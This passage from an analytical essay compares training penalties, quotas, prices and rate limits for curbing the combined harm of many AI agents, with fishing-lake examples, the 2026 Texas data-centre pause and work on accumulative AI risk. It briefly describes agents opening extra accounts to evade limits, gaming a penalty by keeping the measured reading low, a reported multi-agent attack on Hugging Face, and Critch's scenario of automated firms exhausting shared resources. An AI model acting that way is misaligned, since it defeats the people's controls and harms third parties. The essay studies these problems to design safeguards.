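| What happens in situations unlike training? | It still holds, for whatever the office counts | It works if the agent responds to prices | It still holds for each account | It depends on what the model learned |

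Competition is the training penalty's biggest weakness. Suppose two companies each run 1,500 fishing trips a year, and only one trains its agents to stop at 33.3 kg per trip. The careful company takes 50,000 kg and the other takes 75,000 kg, so the lake loses 25,000 kg more than it can replace. To offset this, the careful company would have to stop at 16.7 kg per trip, and its customers could get three times as much fish by switching to the other company.

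Korinek and Balwit call an AI system directly aligned if it pursues its operator's goals, and socially aligned if it also takes account of everyone else it affects. An agent that brings its owner 50 kg is directly aligned. Korinek and Balwit argue that social alignment generally requires outside intervention through norms, laws, markets or architecture. A harbour that refuses landings combines architecture and law.

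### Quota or price?

The standard comparison comes from the economist Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974). He argued that a planner who knew everything could get the same result by setting either a price or a quantity, and that finding the right price takes as much information as finding the right quantity. The two lead to different results when the planner is wrong.

In the lake example, one more kilogram is worth 10 − 0.2q points to a customer who already has q kilograms. With 3,000 trips, a fee of 3.33 points per kilogram should bring the catch to 100,000 kg. If each kilogram is actually worth 1 point more than the office thought, the catch under the fee is 115,000 kg, and if it is worth 1 point less, the catch is 85,000 kg. The quota keeps the catch at 100,000 kg in both cases, but customers miss fish they valued at more than the harm in the first case and catch fish they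 valued at less than the harm in the second.

Let v be the rate at which the value of another kilogram falls as the total catch grows, and h the rate at which its harm rises. Let σ² be the variance of the office's error about the value. In these terms, Weitzman's formula for the advantage of a price over a quota is

σ² × (v − h) / (2v²).

So the fee is better if v is larger than h, and the quota is better if h is larger. In the example, v is 1 point per 15,000 kg, because the value of another kilogram falls by that much as the total grows. If each kilogram always does 3.33 points of harm, h is zero and the fee is better by 7,500 points a year, about 1% of what the catch is worth. If the harm per kilogram instead rises by 3 points over the same 15,000 kg, the quota is better by 15,000 points a year.

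Near a threshold the harm rises far more steeply than that, so the quota is much safer. One of Weitzman's examples is the level of pollution at which a river becomes unfit for swimming. A price is better when each unit does about the same harm and the main uncertainty is how much it costs people to hold back, because a fee lets those who know the cost decide how much to hold back. More uncertainty about the cost doesn't change which instrument is better, but it increases the loss from choosing the wrong one.

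Weitzman also found that prices do better when there are many independent producers, because their errors partly cancel. If agents on 3,000 trips each respond to a fee with an independent error of about 5 kg, the total is typically off by about 270 kg. If every agent is a copy of one model and makes the same 5 kg error, the total is off by 15,000 kg. Weitzman's analysis treats producers whose costs are perfectly correlated as a single producer, and a fleet of copies may come close to being one.

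He also noted that the choice would hardly matter if planners could adjust their instructions continually. A harbour office might revise its fee every week. A training penalty works like a fee, but changing it requires retraining the model, so its errors last longer.

### When nobody knows how many fish there are

Weitzman's formula covers harm within one period. Karp and Hoel (2001) point out that accumulating pollution needs a model that follows the stock over time, and the same applies to fish. The answer can reverse when the uncertainty is about the stock. Jensen and Vestergaard (2003) report that a later paper, Weitzman's *Landing Fees vs Harvest Quotas with Uncertain Fish Stocks* (2002), favours a fee when regulators don't know how many young fish will join the stock. A fee, unlike a quota, can ensure that a chosen number of fish escape the boats.

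The version of the lake in which catches shrink with the stock shows why. A trip lands 50 kg when the lake is full and proportionally less as the stock falls. Suppose fish sells for 1 coin per kilogram, a trip costs 20 coins and the fee is 0.2 coins per kilogram. Boats stop going out when a trip lands 25 kg, because the 25 × 0.8 = 20 coins left after the fee only cover the cost of the trip. The lake is then half full, at 500,000 kg, where regrowth is fastest.

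Suppose an epidemic then cuts the stock to 450,000 kg and nobody in the office notices. A trip now lands 22.5 kg, which earns 18 coins after the fee, so the boats stay in harbour for about six months, until the stock recovers. Under an annual quota of 100,000 kg, the boats could keep catching that much while only 99,000 kg regrew, and the stock would start to collapse, so a quota is safe only if the office keeps counting the fish.

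Hannesson and Kennedy (2005), in *Landing Fees versus Fish Quotas*, simulated fees and quotas and found that quotas can do better when the availability of fish or their price is uncertain. If the selling price in the example rises to 1.5 coins, trips under the fee are worth making until each lands only 15.4 kg, and the stock falls to about 308,000 kg. The fee also gives no protection if the fish swim in schools that are just as easy to find when few fish are left.

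It also depends on someone stopping when a trip is no longer profitable. An agent trained only on kilograms landed would keep making trips while its owner paid the fees, at least until the owner noticed them.

### A volunteer's inbox

Suppose a volunteer has ten hours a week for bug reports and each takes two hours to check, the low end of Robinson's estimate, so the volunteer can check five a week. If more arrive, the backlog grows every week until the volunteer gives up. The harm per report jumps after the fifth, so a quota is the better choice by Weitzman's test. The project could accept five reports and then close its form until the following Monday. This would protect the volunteer's time no matter how many agents were running or who had trained them.

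But a quota of five accepts reports in the order they arrive, regardless of quality. If two hundred agents submit in the first minute and 5% of their reports are right, as Stenberg estimated for curl in 2025, there is only about a 23% chance that the first five include a real flaw. A person who spent a month finding a serious bug would probably submit it after the quota was full.

A deposit would help with that. Suppose each sender pays $50 per report, which the project returns if the flaw is real. A sender whose report has a 5% chance of being right expects to lose $47.50, and one with a 90% chance expects to lose $5. The deposit alone doesn't limit the total, because two hundred confident senders could all pay it. Combining it with a limit of five reports a week would protect the volunteer's time and improve the reports, though a student with a good report and no money would lose out to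 a company with a mediocre one.

Another possibility is to give companies message allowances and let them trade these. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* shows that fixed quantities can be more efficient than tradable ones when the regulated goods aren't perfect substitutes, and that tradable quantities are never the best choice when the goods' benefits are independent. A quiet week for one volunteer doesn't help another who is overwhelmed, and trading would allow all the messages to go to the same person while the total stayed constant.

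### One limit for each account

A rate limit, such as three emails a day, applies to one account over one period, so it is in effect a per-episode budget. The total it allows is the limit multiplied by the number of accounts and the number of periods. If a GitHub project allows each outsider three open pull requests, 400 accounts can open 1,200. The crawlers at SourceHut got past per-address limits in the same way, by using many addresses.

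Registering a hundred boats is expensive, but a script may be able to open a hundred accounts in a few minutes. Rate limits would therefore limit the total only if accounts were scarce, though they are still useful for stopping a single faulty agent that sends the same message in a loop.

A limit on the total requires three things:

- a meter at a point that every unit has to pass, such as the harbour scales
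- one running count for all accounts, held by someone who can refuse the next unit
- a way to tell who is behind each account

The first two are enough to limit the total. Identity matters for dividing it among users, because without identity checks one company with a thousand accounts could use up the year's quota in January. These checks also burden harmless users, since people who contribute under a pseudonym would have to reveal who they are.

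*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) proposes a "governance control plane" for AI agents, whose functions include authority, enforcement, observability, and budget and breaker. These correspond closely to identity, the power to refuse, metering, and a count that can stop the agents. Such a system can count only the agents that go through it, so the lake would still need a harbour office for boats outside the system.

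Metering is sometimes impractical. Weitzman's example is an open-pit mine whose pollution seeps into the ground. Requiring a particular anti-pollution technology is easier than measuring the seepage. Similarly, a website that can't tell who runs which crawler might require all crawlers to use its bulk downloads.

### What a payment taught an agent

A price in the environment can also change what an agent learns, if the agent encounters it during training. *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning*, from January 2026, simulates this with a simple learning agent that moves along a line towards a goal. At each step it can take a fast action that pollutes heavily, a slow action that pollutes moderately, or a detour that removes pollution but leaves the agent worse off. The pollution carries over from step to step and harms a second party, the principal. The agent's only objective is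 to reach the goal quickly.

Without a subsidy, the agent mostly learned to take the fast action, and pollution built up. When the principal gave the agent a flat subsidy for each detour, set to offset the reward the agent lost by taking it, the agent learned to take detours early in each episode. Final pollution fell, and the combined reward of the two parties rose. The subsidy didn't depend on the pollution level, and the agent's own goal stayed the same.

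The result suggests that training in an environment with prices can have much the same effect as adding a penalty to the objective, since the learning algorithm receives only the sum of the environment's reward and the penalty. But the experiment had one agent in a toy world where pollution builds up only within an episode, and the published comparison consists of two graphs.

The accompanying theory shows how a principal could find the right payment without knowing the agent's costs. The principal offers a fixed amount for a batch of episodes, observes how often the agent takes the desired action, and raises or lowers the offer. The proof assumes the agent keeps learning and adapts well to whatever payments it gets. A deployed model that has stopped learning would respond only if its training had taught it to take payments into account.

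Unlike a charge, a subsidy paid to each agent for good behaviour costs more as the number of agents grows, and may attract more of them. If the payment were slightly too generous, an agent could profit by taking detours when there was nothing to clean up.

### The Texas pause

Texas limited a total directly on 3 August 2026, when its governor, Greg Abbott, ordered the state's utility commission and ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, to audit the data centres waiting for a connection before approving any more. According to WTOP News' *Data center approvals in Texas halted until audits completed* (2026), the queue held more than 1,800 projects seeking a combined 474 gigawatts or more, over five times the grid's record demand. About 90% of the new requests came from data centres.

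A pause like this requires no estimate of how many queries people will send or how much electricity each one uses. It covers every company's models, and companies can't get around it by using more efficient chips. It is cruder than a quota because it blocks all new connections while leaving existing ones alone. The Texas Tribune has counted at least 335 data centres already operating in the state, and those still filling up can keep increasing their power use.

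The exceptions were large:

- Data centres that build their own power plants don't need the grid. Their gas generators still pollute the air, which was one of the things opponents objected to.
- El Paso, which has several large data centres, is outside ERCOT's region.
- ERCOT stopped approving the switch-on only of data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 megawatts or more, as National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* explains. Ten centres of 70 megawatts each would draw 700 megawatts without any of them reaching the threshold.

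KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026) put the number of large data centres that could face delays at about 300, far below the 1,800 in the headlines. Many of the requested data centres may never be built. When ERCOT sorted the queue in September, it provisionally placed 204 projects totalling 66.4 gigawatts in its top tier and excluded 373 projects totalling 302.2 gigawatts from its first group study.

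The pause did improve reporting. Jacobs writes in *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects* that the utility commission had earlier asked 377 data centre companies about their water and power use, and only 28 replied. Under the audit, ERCOT got answers from 93% of 465 projects, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. The two groups aren't the same, but the most likely reason for the difference is that projects risked losing their grid connection if they didn't answer the audit. Abbott's letter ordering the audit said that companies that didn't answer the earlier survey had failed to comply with state law, so a legal duty alone had not been enough to make most companies reply.

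A second pause, which Abbott ordered on 21 September for environmental permits, was harder to enforce. In October, campaigners noticed that some construction permits for data centres were going through anyway. The agency suspended them, then shut down its automated filing system, so everyone who used it had to apply on paper, whether or not they were building a data centre.

The agency was issuing permits again by 16 November. As of 28 November, there was no public sign that the pause on grid connections had ended, and ERCOT's findings were due on 10 December.

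Abbott lost his bid for re-election on 3 November. FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* reports that his successor, Gina Hinojosa, had promised an immediate moratorium until lawmakers write stricter rules. A governor's order can therefore change faster than a law. Weitzman noted a related trade-off in 1974. If an executive agency sets prices and the legislature sets quantities, prices are more flexible, but the agency may be more likely to give in to special interests.

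Texas is also using prices. The Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs PUC And ERCOT To Shield Texans* (2026) announced in June that data centres would have to pay for the electric infrastructure they need. A standard contract that the commission's staff proposed in November would bill each large customer a minimum amount based on its contracted peak demand, and would let ERCOT reassign the customer's capacity in some circumstances. The minimum bill would discourage companies from requesting more than they need and help clear speculative projects out of the queue. But it mainly recovers the cost of wires and equipment, and a company that can afford it could still add to the load in the summer hour when the grid is most strained.

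### Where nobody has built a gate

Most places where an agent can do harm have no office that tracks and limits the total. Nobody counts how many unsolicited emails all agents together send to one programmer, or how many abandoned log files they leave on the disks of small companies. Setting a limit in the environment takes money and foresight, and the people harmed may have neither. The volunteers who closed their projects to strangers did so after the flood of submissions had begun.

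A trained reluctance to take other people's time stays with the agent in every environment. Recipients don't have to maintain it, and it can cover harms that are hard to measure, such as a report that is polite and well formatted but wrong. It also acts before the harm occurs, whereas a server that relies on a gate still has to receive every request it rejects.

If the limit sits in the training objective, nobody can be sure what the agent has learned. A penalty on the kilograms caught might teach it to spare fish in general, or only to keep the reading on the scales low, and tests on familiar lakes wouldn't distinguish the two. A gate in the environment doesn't depend on the agent's reasons, but it covers only what it measures. The harbour scales wouldn't register an oil leak, and an agent under pressure to stay within a fish quota might well start taking crayfish.

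Training can also determine whether a gate works at all. An agent rewarded in training only for completing tasks has reason to open a second account when the first reaches its limit. Developers could penalise false identities, extra accounts and attempts to get around a refusal. These acts occur within a single episode, so a grader can see them without estimating N.

### Using both

The simplest combination uses a cap, a price and a trained penalty. Where harm has a threshold and somebody controls the resource, a cap on the total stops the worst outcome. Below the cap, a price that rises as the total approaches it encourages agents to hold back early and leaves the remaining capacity for those who need it most. The trained penalty covers harms that nobody measures.

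A limit in the environment and a penalty in the training objective can together restrict the agent too much if nobody coordinates them. Suppose developers train a fishing agent with a penalty of 3.33 points per kilogram, and the harbour then charges a fee that the agent counts as another 3.33. The agent acts as if the penalty were 6.67 points per kilogram and stops at 16.7 kg per trip. Over 3,000 trips the catch is 50,000 kg, half of what the lake could supply, so the village has less fish for no benefit.

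One remedy is to make the local price an input during training and penalize only the harm that the price doesn't cover. If the developers estimate the harm at 3.33 points and the harbour charges 2, the agent would deduct the remaining 1.33. If the harbour charges the full 3.33, the agent would deduct nothing. Where no price is posted, the agent would deduct the developers' full estimate, which would still depend on a guess about how many other copies were there.

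Caps also need agents that can stop safely. An agent that retries every second after a refusal would add new load, and one that simply stops may leave a job half done. Developers can train for this by closing the gate at random points in an episode and scoring the state the agent leaves its work in. They don't need to estimate how often a real gate will close.

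## Could harm of this kind add up to a catastrophe?

Caps and prices protect a shared resource only where someone has set them up. People disagree about whether harm that nobody limits could grow into a catastrophe for a whole society, and no evidence settles the question. Some argue that it could, even if no AI seeks power. Many agents could each do a little damage, with copies of one model erring in the same direction, and together pass a point of no return before anyone added up the total.

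### Decisive and accumulative risk

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways AI could cause human extinction or a decline from which humanity never recovers. A decisive risk is the possibility of one abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a system far more intelligent than people. An accumulative risk comes from many smaller disruptions that gradually weaken a society until some trigger causes a collapse it can't recover from. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, where each emission seems minor.

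Kasirzadeh illustrates accumulative risk with a story set in 2040. Faked material has made public debate nearly impossible, criminals break into household devices, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then a cyberattack blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people distrust what they are told, and governments are too busy with their own crises to help one another.

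The small harms in this story matter because they use up a society's ability to recover, which is like a shared stock with a threshold. But the story is an imperfect model of harm from AI agents doing ordinary tasks, because criminals and propagandists do much of the damage on purpose and the last blow is large and sudden.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI risks, makes the same division. It lists five accumulative risks: the erosion of shared knowledge, concentration of power, mass unemployment, the locking-in of present values, and enfeeblement, in which people lose abilities by relying on AI. None of the five is the depletion of a natural resource.

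Harm can add up to a large total without being a catastrophe. Suppose people send a billion prompts a day, and each one wastes ten seconds of a stranger's time, valued at $20 an hour. After five years the loss is about $100 billion, but it is spread so thinly that it need not have caused anything to collapse.

### A process that no single agent drives

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, the researcher Andrew Critch describes how a society could decline without any one culprit. A robust agent-agnostic process tends to reach the same result whichever agents carry out its steps. Critch's everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up, and it hardly matters who walks in front.

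In Critch's main story, companies adopt software that does their managers' work. Those that automate less fall behind, so most automate, and they trade with one another faster than people can follow. Their goods are cheap, which makes it hard to prove in court that the companies do any harm. Eventually they use up farmland, drinking water and even oxygen, which people need and the machines don't. Critch retells the story with software replacing engineers before managers, and again with banks that keep up by automating. Both versions end the same way because competition keeps pushing companies to produce more.

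Fixing or shutting down one agent would not stop such a process, just as one careful fishing company can't save a lake if its customers switch to a careless rival. Critch wants agents that strongly prefer not to harm people, and also less competitive pressure on the companies that use them.

The weakest step in the story is the depletion of water and air. Shareholders need both, so an AI that served its owners well would have reason to protect the supply, or to agree on limits with other companies' AIs. The story therefore works only if the AIs serve their owners badly or the companies fail to reach an agreement that would benefit them all. People have failed in this way with fisheries. It is less clear that the failure would last until the water ran out, especially if AI systems could help with negotiation and monitoring.

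### Many losses from one cause

Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes even without competition, which worries insurers. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million through an AI agent's mistake. It expects ten losses a year. If the mistakes are independent, it will see more than 25 losses in a year less than once in 10,000 years. If all the companies use the same model and only a defect in that model causes losses, every company loses at once, so the insurer has a 1% chance each year of owing $1 billion. The average loss is $10 million a year in both cases, but in the second the insurer may go bankrupt.

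*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 80% of deployments depend on three companies' models. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that separately developed models seem to process information in similar ways and may share weaknesses. Switching between developers may therefore help less than it seems to.

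*Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) reports that agents OpenAI meant to work independently acted together in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anyone estimating the harm from many instances should therefore be slow to assume that the instances are independent.

Most insurance coverage for AI agents' mistakes is currently accidental. Trout and colleagues explain that this coverage comes from older policies, such as those for cyberattacks and professional errors, whose prices don't reflect it. They advise insurers to exclude losses from failures at the model providers for now, build a shared record of incidents, and track their total exposure. An insurer has more reason than any single customer to add up losses, because it pays for the losses of many customers. But its total leaves out losses that don't lead to claims, such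 as an evening a volunteer wastes on a bad bug report.

They also describe how a moderate direct loss of about $100 billion could cost the economy several trillion dollars if it set off a slowdown and insurers suddenly withdrew cover. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the collapse of terrorism insurance froze construction projects and grounded aircraft. This is a worst case, and the lead author works for a company that insures AI and would benefit if more businesses worried about such losses.

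### Reasons to expect a correction

Slow harm leaves time to act. At 3,000 trips a year, the fishing village has more than six years to save the lake by cutting to 2,000, and a cut to 1,000 would still work after eleven years. Most physical resources can also be metered. Copies of a model fail together because they are the same, but this also lets a company that runs the model on its own servers restrict or correct every copy with one change.

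The cases on record so far fit this view. The flood of reports and requests harmed open-source projects and small websites, but they noticed it within months and blocked much of it.

Past civilisations have collapsed without humanity dying out, which is also somewhat reassuring. Kasirzadeh considers this objection and replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, citing Covid-19, which spread from one region and disrupted economies everywhere. But the pandemic also counts against the argument, because the disruption did not lead to a lasting global collapse.

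Cutting back can be hard. Bengio and colleagues point out that fixing a model after deployment disrupts the businesses that use it, and that current measures have limited effect. Developers can't recall open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

### How fast harm accumulates and how fast people correct it

The two sides may be right about different harms. Let M be the total harm at which damage becomes irreversible, and a the harm done each day by all episodes together. Let D be the number of days before people notice, and F the number of days they then need to fix the problem. They are in time if

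a × (D + F) < M.

Suppose the village counts its fish once a year and takes another year to agree on a smaller catch. That delay of up to two years is safe at 3,000 trips a year. If cheap agents raise the number to 30,000 trips, half the fish are gone in just over four months and the lake is empty in just over eight. The village could count a full lake one year and an empty one the next, even though each trip still brings back 50 kg.

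Detection also falls behind harm that takes a long time to appear. If use of an agent triples every year and its harm takes two years to appear, the harm visible today comes from only a ninth of all use so far. Even if everyone stopped using the agent today, eight-ninths of the harm would still be to come.

Harm spread over many victims can go undetected even when it occurs immediately. If 100 million people used an assistant that raised the share who become seriously isolated in a year from 5% to 5.1%, 100,000 more people would become seriously isolated. An experiment would need about 750,000 people with the assistant and as many without it to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference.

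Without an experiment, it is also hard to tell cause from effect. Li and colleagues, who compare AI with social media, note that an assistant may make someone lonelier, a lonely person may turn to an assistant, or both may happen. Early evidence on AI companions is mixed. Li and colleagues cite findings that people felt briefly less lonely after using one, while Bengio and colleagues report studies that found more loneliness among frequent users.

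Li and colleagues argue that safety work underestimates harms that depend on a long history of use because it concentrates on vivid catastrophes, single outputs and identifiable incidents. They call this "trajectory neglect". A tester who samples a model's answers and finds nothing unacceptable has not shown that years of use are safe. Li and colleagues don't claim that accumulative harms are as severe as existential threats. They use social media to suggest which mechanisms to study, and don't treat it as proof that AI has the same effects.

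When harm appears suddenly at a threshold, anyone who waits for damage before acting will act too late. The shared disk works normally until someone tries to save a file that doesn't fit, so D has to be measured from the day someone checks the free space. Free disk space is easy to check, but nobody can measure how much more strain public trust or a financial system can take. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that how to recognise early warning signals is still an open question.

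Accumulating harm can also make F longer. Bengio and colleagues cite a clinical study in which doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6% lower after several months of working with it. If the AI then proved faulty, the hospital would switch back to doctors who had lost some of their skill. People can also be slow to correct a harm they have noticed. Scientists have measured the rise of carbon dioxide in the air since 1958, and governments have still not stopped it.

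To shorten the delay, Kasirzadeh recommends separate bodies that each monitor one sector and share their data, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole system. Decisive risks would instead need central control of advanced AI development.

### What expert assessments say

The International AI Safety Report defines systemic risks as those that result from the widespread deployment of highly capable AI across society and the economy. Its 2026 edition covers two such risks, the effects on jobs and on people's ability to think and choose for themselves. The 2025 edition also covered environmental impacts. Bengio and colleagues dropped these impacts to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, not because they judged them to be small.

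A total can hide damage to particular groups. Studies in Denmark and the United States found no link between AI and overall employment, but several others found fewer early-career workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. Bengio and colleagues also warn that companies have less incentive to prevent harm that is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. People are often slow to detect such harm. Policymakers who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society unprotected, but if they act early they may choose ineffective measures.

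Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to rate 24 kinds of AI risk using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. Assuming organisations and governments carry on as they are, the experts on average gave 18 of the risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030. With practical safeguards, all 24 risks stayed above 5% and five stayed above 10%, including environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power.

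Saeri and colleagues say that these percentages summarise the experts' beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies. The study's definition of a catastrophe included either more than a million deaths or a financial loss of more than $100 billion, and ten wasted seconds per prompt could cause a loss that large in five years. Twenty-four independent risks of 5% each would give a 71% chance of at least one catastrophe. The risks overlap, so they cannot be combined this way, but the result suggests that the threshold was low, the experts were pessimistic, or both.

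The survey also grouped risks by subject, not by how quickly the harm builds up. An expert who expected environmental harm from one disaster and another who expected it from billions of small uses would have answered under the same heading. Harm that takes twenty years to build up fell outside the five-year period.
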